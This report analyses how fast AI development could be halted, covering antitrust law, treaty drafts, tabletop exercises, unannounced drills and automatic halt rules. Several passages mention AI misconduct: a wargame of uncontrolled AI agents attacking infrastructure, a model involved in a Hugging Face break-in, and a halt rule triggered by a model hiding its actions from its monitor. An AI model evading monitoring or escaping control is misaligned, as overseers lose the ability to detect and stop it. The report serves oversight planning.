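The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it, and a joint promise to stop training and releasing models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

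The legal risk depends on why the other companies stop. The table gives Felstead's assessment of Alaga and Schuett's three private versions, and of a law requiring developers to stop.

| Version | Why other developers stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | They have promised each other | High |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the auditor | Lower than for an agreement, but still real |
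| Legal duty | The law requires it | Largely disappears |

Firm promises, warnings to rivals and checks on compliance make a joint halt reliable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is a catastrophe, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

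Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. A company can test its models or halt its own training without a waiver, as OpenAI did that summer, but it has more reason to want one before it promises a rival that it will stop.

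Even talking about a slowdown can lead to a lawsuit. In a letter dated September 4 and posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier laboratories to work together on pacing development. Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs would have to prove that an agreement existed, which is hard if each leader was only stating his own view. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to review every conversation with a rival, which takes time.

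Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. They could issue guidance without waiting for Congress, and guidance would be less likely than a broad exemption to shield ordinary price-fixing. But federal guidance does not bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing, so a company that feared cases like the subscribers' might still wait for Congress.

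It is hard to say how much delay competition law has caused. There is no publicly known case of it delaying a halt, and a company that doesn't want to stop may use it as an excuse.

### Calls for agreement between states

On July 28, 2026, AI company staff published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives signed it, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a halt. Their explanation, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

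Governments began making similar requests in the autumn. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, agreeing that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (text reproduced in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they promised to provide shutdown mechanisms and share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

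Shared alerts could help a company learn sooner that a rival had found the same danger. But the Paris Call sets no deadline for sending them and no common limit on risk. A signer could wait months to send an alert, and another could keep training after receiving it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the Paris Call as weak.

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. If they meet that deadline, they will finish about 16 months after the staff statement. A year is also about how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up with a halted United States. The framework might still not give anyone the power to order a halt.

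### The shortest path under a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than people. The full 2025 text of their draft agreement specifies who votes, who inspects and how quickly countries must respond. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a director-general would do the daily work.

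The main halt would begin when the agreement took effect and would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Public access to existing models could continue under monitoring.

After that, the fastest route to a further collective halt would involve no waiting period. If monitoring revealed worrying behaviour, the technical body could pause a whole class of training runs the same day, without a council vote. The director-general could also lower the computing limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the lower limits would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

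A suspected secret training run would take longer to stop.

| Step | Time limit | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Accused country acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | Notice from another country |
| Accused country explains itself | 5 days | Notice, on the natural reading |
| Council approves an inspection | None | n/a |
| Accused country admits inspectors | 24 hours | Council calls for the inspection |
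| Inspectors finish their work | None | n/a |
| Council finds a violation and acts | None | n/a |

If the accused country used all five days and the council approved an inspection at once, inspectors would enter on day six. A country with credible evidence could also request an inspection immediately, which would bring inspectors in after about one day. The limits are set in hours and days so that countries would wait for a ruling before taking drastic action themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the proposal is modeled, allows ten days for an explanation.

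But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites indefinitely. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on measures such as sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

An earlier version of the draft avoided that veto. *Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets up a 15-member council that can approve an inspection by majority vote. Members have 24 hours to seek consensus on changes to the computing limits before a majority decides. Scher and colleagues later preferred a small council because fewer countries would have to agree to a change. That makes talks simpler but gives each member more power to block. If each member independently had a 70% chance of supporting a measure, both members of a two-country council would support it 49% of the time, while at least eight of 15 members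 would do so 95% of the time. A smaller council is therefore not necessarily faster, although real votes are not independent and a great power might ignore a majority.

The two versions also differ on what happens when the international agency does not respond. Under *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, a country could start a declared training run after 30 days without a response, although the agency could extend the period. The later draft requires written approval before the run can start, so slow officials would prevent training instead of letting it begin.

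Negotiating the treaty would probably take far longer than any step it requires. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons on and off for nine years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist. Once it took effect, countries would have 120 days to register their large groups of AI chips and move them to declared sites.

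Countries may also leave inspection rights unused after agreeing to them. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, observes that governments have historically not demanded inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. It proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make the accusation.

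## What tabletop exercises show about decision time

In a tabletop exercise, players act as officials or executives responding to an invented crisis. A facilitator reveals events in stages, and the group has limited time at each stage to decide what to do. RAND, a US research organisation, has run hundreds of these exercises on advanced AI through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. No one appears to have published measurements of how long any group took to get from a warning to a decision, so the results are better evidence of why people hesitate than of how long they take.

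*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. A decision game takes an hour or two, and the players' choices do not affect what happens next. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator often decides what the players' actions achieve, sometimes by rolling dice.

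### Who played and what they chose

RAND's exercises last two hours and require no preparation. Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND-funded runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are taking over factories.

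All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and protect critical infrastructure. Smith and colleagues record no group recommending a halt to training, internal use or public access at an AI company. Some players in every group wanted plans for developing AI quickly during the crisis because they thought the country would need it for cyberdefence.

RAND has published other results under the series title *Infinite Potential*. One report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion push for human-level AI while an American company claims to have it already. Another (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI.

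Senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played a similar exercise, run by RAND Europe with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but none over copies of the new model.

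Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Britain and the United States, covers a much longer period, with each turn representing two years. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. Players sometimes paused AI development before reaching the most advanced systems, and this often prevented a catastrophe. But no team delayed deploying one of those systems because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

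The AI Futures Project runs an exercise in which one player plays the AI. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen players, in which each 30-minute round represented a few months and dice determined the AI's values. The project held roughly 25 exercises while preparing its forecast of AI progress to 2027, according to *AI 2027*, a teaching guide to the forecast.

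Whether players halt AI development can depend on the roles they receive. In one AI Futures game, the US government was very worried about AI and competent enough to act. The players agreed on an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won.

| Exercise | Runs | Players per run | Time in the room | Time in the scenario | Halt chosen |
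|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 11 to 14 | 2 hours | Two meetings a week apart | None recorded at an AI company |
| FlowGPT crisis | 3 | 15 to 20 | One session | Two turns | Players proposed restricting access to the model |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12 | Just under 5 hours on average | 2 years a turn | Sometimes to development, never to final deployment |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 for its forecast | About 12 | 30 minutes a round | A few months a round | Yes, in at least one game |

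Governments and developers have also held exercises but have published less about them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day session that CIGI held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. CIGI calls its findings preliminary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation at a Washington symposium in April 2025.

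Leading AI companies are holding their own war games, according to *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026). *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) reports that they are preparing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Because these exercises start after the disaster, even full results would provide little evidence of how long a company takes to halt a model to prevent one.

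### Why players hesitated

In Robot Insurgency, players hesitated mainly because they were unsure who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to mobilise forces to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to ask China to help lock down networks, which they could not easily do while mobilising forces against it.

Some players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. A company could likewise stop using a suspicious model internally before staff know whether the cause is an outside hacker or the model itself.

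Uncertainty about whether more attacks would follow made players favour aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. An official who thinks the next attack could come tomorrow has a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

Players also doubted that the government could carry out a shutdown. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, whether companies could switch them off selectively, or how much harm a shutdown would do. These doubts may matter less when halting only one company's model. In June 2026, within about a day of Amazon's reported warning, the Commerce Department found a legal power to use against Anthropic.

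Players in several exercises feared rival states. Robot Insurgency players worried that China or another country would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this. In Intelligence Rising, teams playing governments and companies often tried to negotiate as the most advanced systems approached, but usually failed to find a satisfactory deal under time pressure. When they agreed to slow down, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret.

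In the European exercises, officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis. They spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. Acting against a company the state had funded meant admitting a failure.

RAND's American exercises could show little about confusion over who is in charge, because the facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor and the players discussed options their staff had supposedly prepared. In a real crisis, someone would first have to call the meeting and draft the options.

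### Measured minutes, scenario dates and opinions

Most of the times published for these exercises are session and round lengths that the organisers chose. A group that finishes in two hours because the session was scheduled to end then has not shown that a government could decide in two hours. RAND's players also only recommend a course to the president, so the exercise finishes without the binding decision that would end a deliberation delay.

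Dates inside a scenario are even less informative. RAND's designers wrote the week between the two turns of Robot Insurgency into the story, so it is not evidence that investigators would need a week to identify the attacker. Within each turn, the meeting runs at roughly the speed of a real one, and the story skips ahead between turns.

The other games compress time throughout. If "a few months" means three, an AI Futures round runs about 4,400 times faster than real life, and a 45-day delay would pass in 15 minutes. In an Intelligence Rising game of average length with five turns, the same delay would pass in about three and a half minutes. A team in that game that argued over a halt for ten minutes would use up about four months of scenario time, but this wouldn't show that a real government needs four months to decide.

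Claims about how long real institutions would take are judgements by players or authors, not measurements. Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments are usually slow and reactive. Both judgements are plausible, and some of the European players knew their own governments well.

### How far to trust the results

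Many players did not hold the jobs they were playing. Of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, 15 of them junior. The players in the fourth group were all officials, but only one of the 12 in the third group was. Intelligence Rising recruited mostly by word of mouth among people interested in AI, although four of its games were for AI companies. The European exercises matched players to their real jobs more closely.

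Players in these games lose no money by stopping, so they should find it easier to halt than real executives do. That makes the refusals to halt in Intelligence Rising more striking, especially as many players already knew about AI risks. But the game also rewards continuing, because teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waits has no later turn in which to benefit.

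Facilitators also influence the outcome. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, and set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Each team could take only two policy actions per turn, which represented two years. Given this design, it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the review, partly from memory. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

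Four runs would be too few to estimate an average decision time even if someone had timed them. If times varied between groups with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the average of four runs would have a 95% margin of error of about 48 minutes, compared with about 11 minutes for 30 runs. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, which improved the discussion but made the groups harder to compare.

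Lawson's more basic objection is that news media treat a frightening scenario as evidence of the threat. Similarly, a game in which officials respond too slowly to a fast-moving AI can seem to prove that real officials would be too slow, even though the designer chose the AI's speed.

The organisers do not claim to measure delay. Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness", meaning that the exercises should identify the decisions, abilities and plans a crisis would require. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when researchers do not yet know which factors matter, and they kept their format short so that many kinds of people could play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their biases and want other teams to run similar games.

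A tabletop exercise with an artificial timeline can still reveal real problems, such as officials lacking a list of vulnerable systems. RAND plans to repeat its Robot Insurgency exercise with changes, for example by letting players identify the attacker quickly. If RAND timed both versions, it could estimate how much of the discussion was due to uncertainty about who the attacker was.

### A drill that would measure delay

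To measure deliberation delay, a developer would have to test the actual decision-makers at a time they did not expect. The chief executive and board could agree to one unannounced drill within the next year. A small control team, including outsiders, would choose the date and plant a false but realistic test result in the company's records. The team should sometimes choose a weekend, since the alerts at OpenAI in June and July 2026 came on weekends.

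A tabletop exercise on halting AI development should begin with ambiguous evidence. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a suitable structure, though for online manipulation campaigns. Players receive an unclear trigger, then further evidence in stages. At each stage they record how confident they are, what they recommend and what would change their minds. These records would help distinguish an executive who doubted the evidence from one who believed it but did not want to halt development.

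The control team would also record the time of each step. In this invented example, the delay is 88 hours.

| Step | Time | Hours since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Test result enters the log | Saturday, 02:00 | n/a |
| An employee reads it | Saturday, 09:00 | 7 |
| Staff confirm it | Sunday, 15:00 | 30 |
| The chief executive hears | Monday, 10:00 | 19 |
| The company makes a determination | Tuesday, 16:00 | 30 |
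| The chief executive orders a halt to internal use | Tuesday, 18:00 | 2 |

A tabletop exercise that began with the chief executive already present would leave out the first 56 hours, or 64% of the delay. It would therefore leave out most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when a warning did not reach the right people.

In about half the drills, the later evidence should show that the model is safe. Otherwise staff would learn that halting is always right, and the company would not find out how often it raises false alarms. The company could also compare decisions made with and without a deadline by choosing at random which drills have one. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* makes a similar case for experimental wargames, which can produce evidence about how people behave under pressure.

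A company could run surprise drills for on-call staff every month and for executives once or twice a year. No company could put its chief executive through 30 of them, but several developers could pool their results. Governments could run the same kind of drill, starting with a report from a developer and ending with a signed order.

An executive who thought an unannounced drill was real would expect a halt to cost money, an expectation that a tabletop exercise cannot reproduce. The drill's control team would have to intercept the halt order before it stopped any models. It would also have to step in before anyone alerted a regulator or the press, so the drill could not test how quickly a warning reaches outsiders.

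Frequent drills could make employees dismiss a real alarm as another test. The company could require staff to treat every alarm as real until the control team ended the drill. Some would probably still guess that it was a drill, and if they hurried because they knew someone was timing them, the measured delay would be shorter than in a real emergency.

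## Automatic halts fixed in advance

An automatic halt stops training, internal use or public access once a measurement crosses a level set in advance, so nobody has to make a new decision. In the earlier illustration, a company needed 30 days to confirm evidence, and its expected delay was 90 days. The same company would stop after 30 days if it halted automatically on confirmed evidence, or almost at once if it halted on the first unconfirmed result and checked that result during the halt.

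No frontier developer is publicly known to have an automatic halt rule for a whole model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts is similar, but it covers particular activities and relies on staff to carry it out.

### What the rule has to specify

Anyone designing an automatic halt has to make six choices in advance. The table shows these choices for a hypothetical rule about a model that hides its actions from its monitor.

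| Choice | Invented rule | How people could bring discretion back |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Attempts by the model to hide its actions | Argue over what counts as hiding |
| Measurer | An outside evaluator with access to all logs | Restrict the access |
| Level | More than 5 attempts in a day of a million tasks | Raise the number after a near miss |
| What stops | All internal use of the model | Move the work to a closely related model |
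| Override | The board, in writing and with reasons | Override routinely |
| Restart | Two weeks of tests below the level, after a repair | Choose easy tests |

A rule for automatic halts can easily cover too few models. When OpenAI halted the model behind the Hugging Face break-in and the models derived from it, staff needed four more days to find and shut down another version from the same family.

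A company that would lose money from a halt has a reason to report low numbers, so it matters who takes the measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three figures that outsiders could check: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures from inside the company. It presents the figures as information for the public, not as triggers for a halt.

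### How long the stop lasts

An automatic halt can last until the developer meets a fixed condition, whatever anyone thinks of the evidence by then. It can also be a short stop that gives a body time to deliberate, or a stop that holds until a named body lifts it. If the body takes 90 days to decide, and the fixed condition is a new safeguard that takes 120 days to build, a halt tied to the safeguard would last 120 days, while one that the body can lift could end after 90.

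| Design | Days a dangerous model keeps running | Days a safe model stands idle |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic halt | 90 | 0 |
| 14-day stop, after which work resumes until the body decides | 76 | 14 |
| Stop that holds until the body lifts it | 0 | 90 |
| Full stop until the safeguard is ready | 0 | 120 |

The short stop is often a poor compromise. If harm and lost work both build up evenly from day to day, the best choice under the cost-ratio rule is to stop either for the whole 90 days or not at all. A 14-day stop is best only if it makes the body decide sooner. If the body decided within the 14 days, a dangerous model would not run at all and a safe one would lose only two weeks.

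Whether work resumes automatically at the scheduled end of a stop also affects how hard each side tries to settle the question. If it does, the developer only has to wait. If work stays halted until the body rules, the developer has a reason to hand over evidence to get a quick ruling, but the body may be slow to decide. This kind of stop therefore needs a deadline for the body's ruling.

### A rule that fires at 2

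METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. Anthropic's threshold, which does not trigger a halt, is 2, so whether the company has crossed it depends heavily on how the rule is worded.

If Anthropic had promised to halt training at 2, a rule based on the central estimate of 1.97 would have let training continue, while a rule based on the upper end of the range, 3, would have stopped it. The table is based on the assumptions that the range is a 95% interval around 1.97 and that the uncertainty stays proportional to the estimate.

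| Training stops when | Central estimate needed | Result at 1.97 |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate passes 2 | 2.0 | Continues |
| The upper end of the range passes 2 | About 1.3 | Stops |
| The lower end of the range passes 2 | About 3.0 | Continues |
| There is at least a 25% chance that the true figure is above 2 | About 1.7 | Stops |

Under the same assumptions, there was about a 47% chance that the true figure was above 2. A rule based on the central estimate would give the same result as if there were no danger.

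The choice of rule also affects how carefully a company measures. Under the upper-end rule, better measurement postpones the halt. If Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty to 20% either way, the rule would require a halt at a central estimate of about 1.7 instead of 1.3. Under the lower-end rule, imprecise data lets the company avoid a halt, because the lower end of a wide enough range never exceeds 2.

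People would still argue about which models and which earlier period to use in the calculation, and METR's other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The main advantage of fixing a halt in advance is that people could settle these points a year ahead, before anyone knew which answer favoured the company.

An automatic halt might still come slowly if it depends on a long assessment. METR worked inside Anthropic for 78 days, and a rule that waited for a similar assessment would let training continue for that long. For the halt to come quickly, the rule must use a measure that someone can calculate every day or week.

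### Stock-market circuit breakers

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, share trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall stops trading for the day. Falls of 7% or 13% after 3:25 pm do not stop trading.

The circuit breaker that pauses stock trading when the index falls 7% works partly because the index is a public number that updates continuously, so nobody needs to debate whether it has fallen that far. Traders also know exactly when they can trade again. The breaker fired on four days in March 2020. On March 16 the pause gave traders time to absorb the news, but the index kept falling and closed 12% down.

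US regulators have had to revise the levels at which a falling stock market triggers an automatic trading halt. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% in an afternoon, much of it within minutes, but this did not trigger a market-wide halt because the first level was then 10%. A separate rule stopped trading in one major futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Regulators later lowered the first level to 7% and based it on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

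China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 4, 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day and again on January 7, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the system that night.

The two levels were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2.1% (from 95 to 93) would end trading for the day. The equivalent fall in the United States is 6.5% (from 93 to 87). Chinese investors who wanted to sell had to hurry, and their selling pushed the index to the second level within minutes of the restart. Economists call this a magnet effect.

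An AI developer close to a limit could behave like those sellers. It could rush to finish a training run. It could also generate training data for later use, as the AI Futures Project warns could happen before a pause. A mild first halt would reduce the problem, since the developer would gain less by acting before it took effect.

### Automatic reactor shutdown

Nuclear reactors shut down automatically, or "trip", when instruments detect conditions such as too much power or too little cooling. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A trip cuts the current, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds. If a fault cuts power to the magnets, the rods also fall and the reactor shuts down.

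Many reactors use four separate sensors to monitor a condition and shut down automatically when any two detect it. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real problem. If the sensors fail independently, the two-out-of-four rule reduces the chance of a needless shutdown to about 0.06% and the chance of a miss to about four in a million.

Automatic shutdowns can fail. At the Salem plant in New Jersey on February 25, 1983, the automatic shutdown signal went out, but the circuit breakers failed to open and cut the current. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The same fault had occurred three days earlier, but no one noticed because an operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. To know whether its automatic halt worked, an AI company would likewise have to test it without staff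 intervening.

An automatic halt does not remove all the danger. In March 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat and melted after the tsunami knocked out the cooling. Similarly, a halt to training would not recover a stolen copy of the model.

Reactor trips work mainly because engineers know from physics which temperatures and pressures are dangerous. AI developers have no comparable theory of when a model becomes dangerous. They could copy the two-out-of-four rule by combining a capability index with measures such as staff output, training loss and attempts to evade monitoring. But those measures are much less independent than good sensors, since one strong model could raise several of them at once.

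### What current proposals would automate

Some AI proposals from 2026 would require little judgement once in force, while others would give the same difficult judgement to different people. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what "pacing" AI means in practice, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a good one first.

#### Waiting periods

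The simplest automatic halt is tied to a date. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes keeping new models out of AI research for perhaps nine months after training. Nobody would have to show that a model was dangerous, because the halt would apply to every new model and end automatically.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a shorter waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to judge which models qualify. Anthropic will try a 14-day version for each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

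Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much these periods would delay automation. If a period of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

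Either version would stop one internal use of a model, but training and public access could continue. Companies could still dispute when a model they keep updating had "finished" training, and auditors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research.

#### Shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project has also proposed that companies use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave 5% for improving models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead suggest a single cap on work that improves capabilities, for example 15% of computing power. In their illustration, a company without the cap uses 64% for this work. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

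A cap on capabilities work removes the argument over whether a particular model is dangerous, but people would argue about which work counts towards it. For example, an experiment on making models easier to supervise might also make them more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful work towards the cap because they consider it worse to miss real capabilities work than to restrict harmless work.

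*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer version of the proposal, suggests publishing audited accounts every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says fall outside the cap. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%.

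#### Risk ceilings and safety cases

Under another AI Futures Project proposal, outside assessors would estimate the existential risk each company poses, meaning the chance that AI permanently disempowers or destroys humanity. Each company would have to keep its risk below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. Three companies at that ceiling would together reach a 40% risk in about 17 months. The project uses 40% to illustrate how low the United States might keep the total risk by acting alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% if it developed AI at full speed.

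The rule depends on assessors' opinions, even though it uses a numerical limit. If three assessors estimated the monthly risk at 0.5%, 0.8% and 2%, a simple average would be 1.1% and the company would have to cut its risk or stop. If the most worried assessor had half the weight of each of the others, the average would be 0.92% and the company could continue. The proposal would fix the same weights for every company so that officials couldn't adjust them to favour one, but the assessors would still have to choose their estimates.

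Some people in the industry favour a stop that holds until outside auditors accept the company's safety argument. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors under pressure to let progress continue might then accept weak ones, and the company would carry on with official approval. He also thinks this approach could stop development too late.

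#### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A similar "breakout time" rule for AI would be based on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. One version sets the target at two to three years, so that the true time would probably be at least one year even if the estimate were badly wrong.

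Breakout time measures whether officials would have time to react, which is what they most need to know. But for AI it is a forecast, and experts would disagree about it more than about a quantity of uranium, so a rule based on it would move nearly all the discretion to the forecasters. The permitted level could also fall after a new discovery, and officials might then have to order companies to stop using or even delete models they already had.

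#### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that would rely partly on log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) attributes most of modern AI's intelligence to better prediction. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

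OpenAI could move through that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the figure for OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since February. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the old rate and about 47 days at the new one. A committee that needed 90 days to interpret a result at 0.70 would still be deliberating when the next model reached 0.68.

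Loss is a precise number, but it can rank models in the wrong order because reinforcement learning improves a model without changing its pretraining loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) relays a comparison of two OpenAI models that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made in December. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

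Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but would add other measures before using it to set limits: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover what loss leaves out, but Anthropic and METR interpreted the speed-up differently for months. Someone also has to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results.

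Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, the fragments that a model predicts one at a time. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second looks much closer to a limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference.

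| Proposal | Judgement it removes | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month limit | Whether a new model is dangerous | What counts as AI research |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Whether a new model is dangerous | Which models qualify, and whether to extend the period |
| Cap on computing power | Whether a model is dangerous | Which work improves capabilities |
| Limit on loss | Whether a model has crossed the line, once everyone agrees on the test | Where to set the limit and when to lift it |
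| Risk ceiling | What to do once the assessors have reported | How large the risk is |
| Breakout time | What to do once the forecast is in | How long a team would need |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. This resembled an automatic halt, but Anthropic would measure this itself, and its board could amend the policy.

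Anthropic replaced the promise on February 24, 2026, writing that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

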